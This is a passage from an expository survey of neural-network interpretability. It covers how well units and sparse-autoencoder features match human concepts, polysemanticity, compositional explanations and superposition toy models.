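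Other researchers have changed the axes along which the nonlinear step acts. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that a network's activations tend to line up with those axes even when the axes differ from the units' own. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), notes that the earlier work lacked a comparison with functions that treat all directions alike. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) proposes such functions, which give the same result whether a rotation is applied before or after them. If every step in a network were like this, its units would be arbitrary axes, and a unit that matched no concept would need no explanation.

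### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation removed many of AlexNet's matches without reducing its accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it has an effect similar to a random rotation. Their intuition is that it "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale, which lets the network easily rotate its axes during training.

This explanation is incomplete at best. Fully whitened activations would vary equally in every direction, but standard batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and does not remove the correlations between units. AlexNet also still has its ReLU steps, and rotating activations before a ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating them after it. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, but Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating its activations reduced its matches, so its axes could not already have been arbitrary.

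Normalisation can even favour the unit axes. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* explains that layer normalisation, a related technique, can do so because each of its learned scaling factors applies to one unit. Batch normalisation usually has such factors too.

Rotating the batch-normalised AlexNet would be a simple test of Bau and colleagues' suggestion. If its units are already close to random mixtures, rotating them should remove few of the remaining matches. A large fall would mean the units still match concepts more often than random mixtures do, and that batch normalisation reduces the matches in some other way.

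### Whether different networks settle on the same axes

A network may need particular axes even if others would also have worked. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of small ResNets (ResNet20s) from different starting weights and paired up their units to make the activations agree as closely as possible. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the agreement. Trained pairs agreed less than pairs with random weights, except in the narrowest networks. They conclude that training does not lead to a unique set of axes.

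*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the units of separately trained image classifiers agree better than chance, and that the agreement declines as one network is gradually rotated. The pattern held for networks with different architectures and training images. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the two studies use different baselines. Units in different networks can agree better than they would after a rotation and still be far from identical.

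De Varda and colleagues matched each unit in one language model to the most closely correlated unit in another, then checked the correlation on sentences they had not used for the matching. Across 12 models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the native units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the native units had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. When the researchers searched for the best possible rotation instead, the agreement was much higher than with the native units. They call the axes "partially canonical" and cite related work by Khosla and colleagues, which found that vision networks come much closer to the best possible alignment.

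Nonlinear steps can't fully explain this result, because de Varda and colleagues studied the models' residual stream, where no such step acts on single units. In models of five sizes, the advantage of the native axes averaged only 0.003 before training and grew to 0.014 by the end. The researchers suggest that the training procedure may be partly responsible, since the commonly used Adam optimiser scales each weight's updates separately.

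*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and their adjacent layers are linearly similar, their single-unit axes must also agree. AlexNet and VGG-16 don't meet the minimality requirement, since many of their units can be removed with little loss of accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular unmatched unit in either one has a counterpart in another network.

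These studies average over both units that would match a dictionary and units that wouldn't. Reporting agreement separately for the unmatched units, before and after rotating them among themselves, would show whether they recur across networks more than random mixtures of them do.

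## Units that respond to several unrelated concepts

Some units mix concepts even in a layer that no one has randomly rotated. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out the possibility that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because feature visualization produced images of cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A unit that responds to several concepts people regard as unrelated is called polysemantic.

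A unit for pets fires on both dogs and cats, but it is not polysemantic, because people already have a concept that covers both. A unit for white cats is not polysemantic either. It fires only where "white" and "cat" both apply, whereas a polysemantic unit fires in some places for one concept and in other places for another.

Olah and colleagues say that neural networks often contain polysemantic units, which make a network hard to follow from layer to layer. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Language models have such units too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which each neuron in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

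### When mixing leaves a unit unmatched

Suppose a unit fires on a share *q* of all pixels and splits this firing equally among *k* concepts that don't overlap, each covering a share *p*. The unit then has *q/k* of all pixels in common with each concept, and its best score is

$$
\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{q/k}{q + p - q/k} = \frac{1}{k(1 + p/q) - 1}
$$

If each concept is exactly as large as the firing region, this becomes 1/(2*k* − 1). The score is 0.33 for two concepts and 0.20 for three, and it falls to the cutoff of 0.04 only at 13 concepts. When the concepts are larger, the score reaches the cutoff with far fewer of them. The table gives the best IoU for a unit that fires on 0.5% of pixels (own calculation).

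| Share of pixels each concept covers | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts | Concepts needed to leave the unit unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 13 |
| 2% | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.071 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 2 |

A mixed unit can therefore easily pass the cutoff and be labeled with just one of its concepts. Conversely, an unmatched unit isn't necessarily mixed, since a unit that responds to only one very common or very rare concept also goes unmatched.

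Real units will rarely divide their firing equally among concepts, and this makes a misleading label more likely, because the label depends only on the concept with the largest share. The InceptionV1 unit, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, might well be labelled a cat detector. Broden counts a cat's face and a cat's legs as "cat", so both responses would add to the same score, and the label would leave out the car fronts.

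### Describing a unit by a formula

Network dissection can match each unit to only one concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula covers a definite set of pixels, just as a single concept does, so IoU can still measure its overlap with the unit's firing.

There are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, and there are about 12 billion ways to chain three different ones with AND, OR and AND NOT, counting different orders separately (own arithmetic). They therefore used beam search, which first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. In each later round, it combines the current ten with every concept in the dictionary, scores the new formulas and again keeps the ten best, until the formulas reach a maximum length. Each of these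 rounds requires roughly 33,000 comparisons (own arithmetic).

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts (ordinary network dissection) to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. One unit passed the cutoff as a "bullring" detector with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excludes football fields. The single label was too narrow, but the concepts the unit responded to were related.

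To find out how many units were mixtures, Mu and Andreas looked at a random sample of 128 units along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The 88 consisted of:

- 50 units whose formula lists related words, such as kinds of tower;
- 28 units whose formula lists unrelated words, although the images have something visible in common;
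- 10 units that detect a special case of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

These shares describe the whole layer. Mu and Andreas don't report them separately for units whose best single concept fell below the cutoff, so the proportion of mixtures among unmatched units could be higher or lower than 31%.

### Why longer formulas fit better

A longer maximum length can never lower the best possible score, because the shorter formulas are still allowed. It is also fairly easy to raise it. Suppose a formula has an IoU of *I/U*, and the search adds "OR *c*", where *c* covers *n* pixels outside the formula and the unit fires on *o* of them. The score becomes (*I* + *o*)/(*U* + *n* − *o*), which is an improvement whenever

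$$
\frac{o}{n - o} > \frac{I}{U}
$$

At an IoU of 0.059, an added concept qualifies if the unit fires on at least 5.6% of the concept's pixels. That is 11 times the unit's average rate, so most concepts will not qualify. But a scene class with ten images would qualify if the unit happened to fire on a little over half of one image, and the search covers more than a thousand concepts (own arithmetic).

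*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) notes that with no limit on explanation length, its estimate of the best achievable IoU would converge to 1. A high score would then be useless as evidence. Most later work limits explanations to three concepts, which reduces this problem but doesn't measure how large it is.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, recommend reporting other measures beside IoU for this reason. Two of them separate the errors that IoU combines: the share of the unit's firing that the label covers, and the share of the label's area on which the unit fires. Their averages for the top 0.5% of activations were:

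| Network | Label | IoU | Share of firing that the label covers | Share of the label's area where the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | one concept | 0.05 | 14% | 15% |
| ResNet-18 | three-concept formula | 0.08 | 15% | 18% |
| AlexNet | one concept | 0.03 | 15% | 13% |
| AlexNet | three-concept formula | 0.05 | 14% | 11% |
| DenseNet-161 | one concept | 0.05 | 7% | 15% |
| DenseNet-161 | three-concept formula | 0.06 | 11% | 13% |

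In AlexNet, formulas raise the average IoU from below the 0.04 cutoff to above it, yet they cover slightly less of the firing than single concepts do. This can happen because IoU also depends on how much of the label's area the unit fires on, and it tends to be higher when the two shares are balanced. A label with shares of 40% and 3% scores 0.03, while one with 14% and 11% scores 0.07 (own arithmetic). Passing the cutoff with a formula is therefore weaker evidence than passing it with one concept. In all three networks, at least 85% of the average unit's strongest firing falls outside its formula. Mu and Andreas suggest that what their formulas leave unexplained could be noise, mistakes by the unit or concepts that Broden lacks.

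As a more direct control, La Rosa and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, where it kept returning unions of common colours and general concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". They call these default labels, which the search returns when activations are random. In a trained ResNet-18, none of the 128 units they sampled had a default label for its strongest activations. Some of these units were probably unmatched, because the layer's single-concept scores averaged only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lack of default labels therefore counts against the idea that unmatched units in this layer fire at random, although a specific formula can still be wrong.

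As with open-vocabulary labels, the best check is to test the formula on new images, and Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend this. Mu and Andreas do not mention setting images aside for such a test, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises them for not validating their method's "groundedness". But Mu and Andreas did use some formulas to predict mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", so they edited a photograph to make the water blue, and the network's prediction changed to "grotto". This is evidence for that formula, but they chose such examples by hand.

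Even the best-scoring formula may be hard to identify. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find it among formulas of up to three concepts, and compared its results with those of beam search. The formulas differed for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Most of the gains in IoU were tiny, but the formula's meaning could still change. For one unit, "(table OR sink) AND white" scored 0.036 and "(white AND table) OR sink" scored 0.040.

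Some formulas also include conditions that cannot be tested on the available images. Beam search described another unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so the exclusion applies only to flowers. Choosing a formula is hardest for unmatched units. La Rosa and Gilpin report that their search slows down considerably when a unit's IoU is below 0.04, because many combinations then fit about equally well.

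### Including weaker activations

Examining only a unit's strongest activations can also make it look more uniform than it is. La Rosa and colleagues used an algorithm that groups similar values to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. They searched for a three-concept formula for each range. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

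The weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest, but 93% of its labels were default labels like those from untrained networks. A wide range and a broad formula can overlap a lot even when they are unrelated. For example, a range that included 34% of all pixels and a formula that covered 54% would have an IoU of 0.26 by chance (own arithmetic).

Over all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units to be polysemantic and about 15% to be highly specialised, though they warn that these judgements are subjective. The rise from Mu and Andreas's 31% partly reflects a stricter standard, since a unit now counts as specialised only if all its labels are related. If each range had an independent 31% chance of looking mixed, 84% of units would look mixed in at least one range (own arithmetic). This is only an illustration, because a real unit's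 ranges are not independent, but it shows that a large rise is possible even if weak activations are no more mixed than strong ones.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models. It breaks a neuron's activations into semantic components, clusters them and writes a separate explanation for each cluster, then revises each explanation by checking it against the neuron's activations. The paper reports that this method reveals hidden polysemanticity and predicts activations significantly better than writing one explanation in a single pass. As with longer formulas, fitting several explanations instead of one should by itself bring some improvement.

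### How the vocabulary decides what counts as mixed

Mu and Andreas's 31% excludes 28 units whose formulas combine unrelated words. One of these has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but Mu and Andreas saw vertical rails in the images it responds to, a concept that Broden doesn't label. If they had judged by the words alone, they would have counted 68 of the 128 units, or 53%, as polysemantic (own arithmetic).

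Oikarinen and colleagues' example of a unit for pets is the simplest case of this dependence. The formula "dog OR cat" picks out the same pictures as "pet", so both have an IoU of 1 (own arithmetic). The unit detects one concept if the dictionary includes "pet", but two if it has only "dog" and "cat". Since the unit itself doesn't change, polysemanticity, as usually defined, is a relation between a unit and a vocabulary.

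*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces hand-made labels with a segmentation model that marks whatever concepts the user lists, at several levels of detail. After seeing the formulas, the user can add concepts to the vocabulary or remove them, then run the search again. For example, someone who saw "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" could add "vertical rails" and might get one concept instead of three.

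Human vocabulary changes as well. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. But if any new word were acceptable, no unit would be polysemantic. Someone could define "catcar" as a cat face, a cat leg or the front of a car, and the InceptionV1 unit would then detect one concept. "Pet" seems a better concept than "catcar", but a higher IoU cannot be the reason, because both could score 1.

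### What else could make a grouping real

A real grouping should extend beyond the examples used to define it. If a unit that fires on dogs and cats detects pets, it should also fire on rabbits and hamsters, but it shouldn't if it detects only "dog OR cat". With an invented category like "catcar", which combines cats and cars, there is no way to tell what the next member would be. This test is useful, but someone has to think of a concept to test first, so a failure may only mean that they chose the wrong one.

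A network's own activations can be used to measure how similar images are without naming any concepts. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activated a unit in InceptionV3 and compared them by the activity of all 2,048 units in that unit's layer. They grouped images that produced similar activity into clusters. One unit's images separated into apples and sports fields, with much larger distances between the clusters than within them. The images for another unit, which responds to many kinds of elliptical object, formed a single cluster even though the objects belong to different categories.

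The number of clusters depends on how far apart two groups must be to count as separate. Another unit responded to underwater scenes, some with scuba divers. O'Mahony and colleagues found two concepts at one distance threshold, divers and general underwater scenes, but only one at a higher threshold. With this measure, researchers must choose a distance threshold instead of the words that describe a concept. They can still use it to rank groupings, since apples and sports fields are further apart than divers and coral, but there is no natural threshold at which a unit becomes polysemantic.

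Researchers can also examine a unit's inputs. Olah and colleagues traced the weights leading into curve detectors and found a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of firing. Finding that cat features and car features reached the InceptionV1 unit from separate groups of earlier units would support calling it a mixture. Separate inputs would not be enough to prove it, though. A dog's head looks very different from the front and from the side, so a unit that detects dog heads from any angle may also need to combine different inputs.

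How later layers use the unit's output may matter more, and it corresponds to Freiesleben's requirement that a concept have a role in the network's predictions. If later layers treat a unit's responses to dogs and cats in the same way, the network is using the two as one category. Whether they do depends on the task. A network that names breeds must tell dogs from cats somewhere, while one that classifies scenes could use either as a sign of a home.

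Grouping by use can also separate things that people group together. Chormai and colleagues look for sets of directions that contribute separately to a prediction, and they split VGG-16's evidence for "basketball" into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Here too, the researchers chose the number of parts, which was four.

One of Mu and Andreas's examples shows that a network can use an apparently arbitrary grouping of concepts as a single category. A unit in their ResNet-18 contributes to the class "clean room" and also detects ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". In this case the later layer did not separate the two meanings, so the grouping affected the output and led to a mistake.

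The igloo trick did not work consistently on the other networks that Mu and Andreas tried, which suggests that this grouping was specific to one network, but turning the water blue produced the same mistake in many of them. A grouping that recurs in separately trained networks is more likely to reflect something in the images or the task, although networks trained on the same photographs can also learn the same accidental associations.

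## When a layer holds more features than units

If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several features, whether or not those features are related. Researchers call this superposition. It may be why ice, igloos and clean rooms share a unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to follow by hand.

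### The toy model

Each of their networks receives *n* numbers, passes them through a layer of *m* units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and has to give the original numbers back:

$$
h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)
$$

Each number in *x* stands for one feature, and column *W<sub>i</sub>* of the weight matrix *W* is the direction in which the layer stores feature *i*. Multiplying by *W<sup>T</sup>* reads each feature back along its direction, and *b* adds a constant to each reading. Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they knew all the features in advance, whereas nobody knows all the features of an image classifier in advance. Each feature is 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

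Training reduces the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance *I<sub>i</sub>*:

$$
L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2
$$

Suppose that only feature *i* is active, with the value 1. The loss is then

$$
I_i\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2
$$

The first term is the error in reading back the active feature. The second adds up the false readings of all the other features, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Each false reading depends on the product *W<sub>j</sub>* · *W<sub>i</sub>*, which is zero for perpendicular directions. If the product is negative, ReLU turns the false reading into zero, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss. A small positive product adds little, because a negative *b<sub>j</sub>* can cancel it. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and the networks that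 Elhage and colleagues trained without it stored only as many features as they had units.

Overlap does this little harm only when one feature is active at a time, so sparsity matters. With five features, each independently active on 5% of inputs, 90% of the inputs that have any active feature have exactly one. If each feature is active on half of the inputs, the figure falls to 16% (own arithmetic).

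The smallest case has two features and one unit. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store them in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. A positive *h* stands for the first feature and a negative one for the second, and errors occur only when both are active. If the features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*, the average loss is *p*²/3 for the opposed pair and *p*/3 − *p*²/4 for dropping one feature and always outputting its average. The opposed pair is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, and at *p* = 5% its loss is about 19 times smaller (own arithmetic).

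Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off with five features of differing importance and two units. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

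### Five features in two units

Take five directions of length 1 at intervals of 72°, with the first lying along unit one. Each feature's weight on unit one is the cosine of its angle, and its weight on unit two is the sine. (The calculations in this example are own arithmetic.)

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit one | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
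| Unit two | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

If feature 1 alone is active, with a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0. To remove the two 0.31s as well, the network can lengthen all five directions to 1.20 and subtract 0.45 from every reading before ReLU, which gives 1 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. The result is accurate only when the active feature's value is 1, since a value of 0.5 would now give a reading of 0.28. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained made the same kind of adjustment.

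The problem is worse when two features are active. If the directions again have length 1 and neighbouring features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, each reads 1.31, the figure that *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives for the same pentagon. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, both read only 0.19, while the inactive feature 2 reads 0.62. The two units have the same values as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.62, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

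Nothing in this network acts on the two units separately, so rotating the layer leaves the output unchanged as long as the readings rotate with it. But no rotation makes a unit respond to only one feature. A unit responds positively to every feature within 90° of it, and that half circle always contains two or three corners of the pentagon. At most one feature can lie exactly along a unit, because no two features are 90° or 180° apart, and even that unit responds to other features.

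This limits what a test that only rotates the units can show. In the earlier example with cats, cars, trees and lamps, one rotation gave every feature its own unit, but no rotation does that for the pentagon. Someone could test every rotation of the pentagon against a dictionary that names all five features and find only mixed units. Finding the features requires trying directions that are not perpendicular to each other.

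AlexNet's units lose matches under random rotation, which shows that they are better axes than random ones, but they may not be the best directions in the layer, and the layer may hold more than 256 features. A layer of 256 units has only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of units. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/16 (own arithmetic). So even if a layer's unmatched units were no more coherent than random mixtures of themselves, they could still carry definite features that no rotation would line up with single units.

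### Clean and mixed units in the same layer

AlexNet applies ReLU to the units, whereas the toy model applies it only to the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the narrow layer, using five units and ten features of decreasing importance. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is active | Features with a unit to themselves | Features that share the remaining units |
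|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 3 features in 2 units |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features in 3 units |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features in 4 units |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 8 features in 5 units |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 features, each on its own pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs (own arithmetic), so in the last row each feature has a pair that no other feature uses.

The middle rows contain both clean and mixed units, and at 20% to 50% the most important features keep units of their own. If image classifiers behave similarly, the same layer should contain both matched and unmatched units, with the matched ones holding the most important features. That would fit the 2020 finding that units important to many classes tend to match a concept well.

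Classifiers may not behave this way. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they note that this version of the toy model doesn't benefit from the ReLU on its units and avoids using it where possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, still lists superposition as one of the field's hypotheses.

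The widened AlexNets that Bau and colleagues trained give mixed evidence on whether a shortage of units forces concepts to share units. The number of distinct concepts rose at first, as one would expect from such a shortage, but hardly grew once the layer had more than 768 units. The shortage may have ended there, the extra units may have taken on features that Broden doesn't list, or the wider layers may have stored still more features and stayed as crowded as before.

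### Mixed units without a shortage

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument that when a layer has more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit. But polysemantic units do not imply superposition, because a random rotation fills a layer with them even if it has exactly as many features as units.

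Some calculations also need mixtures. To multiply two quantities *x* and *y*, a network can use the identity

$$
xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}
$$

with one group of units for *x* + *y* and another for *x* − *y*. A unit in the first group fires when either quantity is large. Someone who varied one quantity at a time would call it polysemantic, although the layer has only two features to represent and plenty of units.

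Other mixed units may be accidents of training. Suppose a layer has 256 units and only 100 features. The random starting weights connect each feature a little more strongly to one unit than to the others, and training might strengthen that connection. If each feature's unit is a random draw, about 68 units will end up with one feature, 15 with two or more, and 173 with none (own arithmetic). Training may not separate two features that share a unit. As long as other units help to tell them apart, sharing causes errors only when both are active. Rare features are so seldom active together that random variation in training, or a penalty on large weights, could outweigh the benefit of separating them.

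Retraining a network from different starting weights should help distinguish accidental pairings from superposition, because accidental pairings ought to change. In the toy models, the data influenced which features overlapped. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together tended to end up in perpendicular ones where there was room. Groupings shaped by the data in this way should recur across retrained networks. The unit for ice and clean rooms seemed specific to a single network, which fits an accident somewhat better, but it is only one unit.

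### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If the features do outnumber the units, a method for finding them has to allow more directions than units. A sparse autoencoder does this. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the standard form, written here with *a* for the layer's activity on one input:

$$
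z = \sigma\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{T}(a - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{T}z + b
$$

The list *z* is usually several times longer than *a*, and the function σ sets most of the entries in *z* to zero. Each entry corresponds to one row of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, which is a direction in the original layer. The autoencoder rewrites the layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Training adjusts the weights to keep the difference between *a* and *â* small while penalising active entries. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the *K* largest entries.

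The pentagon shows the effect of the sparsity requirement. If the two units have the values 0.31 and 0.95, these could come from feature 2 with the value 1, or from features 1 and 3 with the value 1.62 each. A penalty on the sum of the feature values favours the first description, because 1 is less than 3.24. That is the right choice if features are rarely active together. But when features 1 and 3 are both active at 1, the description with the smallest sum is feature 2 at 0.62, so the autoencoder wrongly identifies feature 2 as active (own arithmetic). The autoencoder recovers a network's features only to the extent that they are sparse.

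### Whether learned features are easier to name than units

If units match concepts badly because of superposition, the features learned by sparse autoencoders should match them better. The largest recent test on vision models is *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They object that network dissection only tests single units against Broden's vocabulary, so they asked people about learned features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders with ten times as many features as the layer has dimensions on six vision transformers, and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

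Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it fired, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then clicked on a new image where they expected the feature to fire. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50.

Colin and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people saw examples of images that strongly activated a single unit, then chose which of two new images activated it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give little information about it, people still chose correctly more than half of the time. The last column of the table gives these baselines.

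| Network | What people judged | Task | Score | Score without useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | units | choose an image | 83% | 60% |
| ViT-B/32 | units | choose an image | 80% | 54% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | learned features | click on the place | 86 | 50 |
| ViT-S/16, trained on class labels | learned features | click on the place | 80 | 50 |
| CLIP | learned features | click on the place | 80 | 50 |
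| DINOv3 | learned features | click on the place | 80 | 50 |
| SigLIP | learned features | click on the place | 71 | 50 |
| DINOv2 | learned features | click on the place | 71 | 50 |

The table shows that people can often predict both kinds, but 86 and 83% can't be compared because the two scales measure different things. Colin and colleagues also chose their features for importance, taking the three that contributed most to the network's prediction for each of 559 images. This gave 500 to 1,300 different features per network, out of 3,840 or 7,680. The thousands they left out may be harder to understand.

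Participants found it harder to say what a feature represents. Colin and colleagues measured how well each written description fitted the images. Chance on this measure is 0.19, and scores went up to 0.35. The six networks' medians lay between 0.253 and 0.274, roughly 40% to 50% of the way from chance to 0.35 (own arithmetic). Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide either. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although independent descriptions agreed least for that network and its click scores were the lowest of the six.

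A fair comparison of units and features needs the same measure for both. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* applied its interpretability index to both in a vision model, and the directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than the units. But K-means, a much simpler method that groups similar activations, produced directions that scored higher still.

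O'Mahony and colleagues also used clustering to split the InceptionV3 unit that responds to apples and sports fields. They averaged the layer's activity over the images in each cluster and treated the average as a direction. Feature visualization produced round shapes with an apple's stem cavity for one direction and large green fields for the other, though it had produced nothing recognisable for the unit itself. In a small test of directions from the layer's first eight units, eight people always picked out the image that didn't belong.

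These results are good evidence that some directions are easier to name than individual units, but weaker evidence of superposition. Some directions would also be easier to name than units in a layer without superposition if its features didn't line up with individual units.

Klotz and colleagues compared learned features with human labels, as network dissection does, for the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They looked for features that fire on the images annotated with a given attribute. A small group of features consistently matched an attribute better than any single feature did. One reason is that an autoencoder can split a concept such as "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, neither of which matches the label well.

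Larger sets of features also match more labels by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an autoencoder with random weights. They also test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Enlarging the set improved the statistical match but tended to make the features respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Some of the additional matching features must therefore respond to things that merely occur with the attribute.

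Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example from DINOv3 in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They score overlap with F1, a measure related to IoU that also runs from 0 to 1. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the best single feature in one autoencoder scored 0.45. Requiring five features to be active at once raised the score to 0.77.

### The coffee feature

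It is harder to tell whether learned features are the network's own, meaning that the network represents and uses those properties rather than others. Two 2026 studies of language models test the names people give to such features.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model had labelled the features. Some labels fit their features well. For example, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and when Ronge and colleagues strengthened it, Llama named coffee as its favourite drink.

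A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". It responds to the letters "coff", which the model processes as a single piece of text. Another feature, labelled as being about Morocco, also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

Labels that sound right may still not distinguish one feature from another. In one layer, five features had descriptions that mentioned coffee, such as one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten test phrases to suit each description. The intended feature responded most strongly in only two of the five lists, where random assignment would give one on average (own arithmetic). Other features were active on almost all text, including one labelled as references to climate change, which was active on 97% of text pieces.

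Ronge and colleagues say that these are examples, not a representative sample, so they give no failure rate. The coffin case is also a better objection to the label than to the feature. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature therefore affected the output as one would expect of a feature for "coff". By Freiesleben's two conditions, it represents coffee poorly and the letters "coff" fairly well.

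### Features for letters

Zhang and colleagues chose the words, or pieces of words, that begin with a given letter, because membership in that category is never in doubt. They used 36 sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 pieces of text. For each letter, they selected the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the pieces beginning with it.

Only 5% of autoencoder-letter pairs produced a feature that matched the letter's category. Most of the features were too broad. The one for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the features generally favoured pieces with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues summarise the pattern as roughly "the letter near the start". An ordinary test would not have revealed the difference, because a rule for *b* scored 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

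The 5% figure depends partly on the selection rule. A letter spread over several features, none of which reaches 70%, would count as a failure, and elsewhere in the same paper combinations of features do much better than single ones. Still, the result counts against the expectation that learned features follow human categories, since few categories are as well defined as a first letter. People can easily understand a feature such as "the letter near the start", though nobody would have put it in a dictionary beforehand.

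### Different runs and untrained networks

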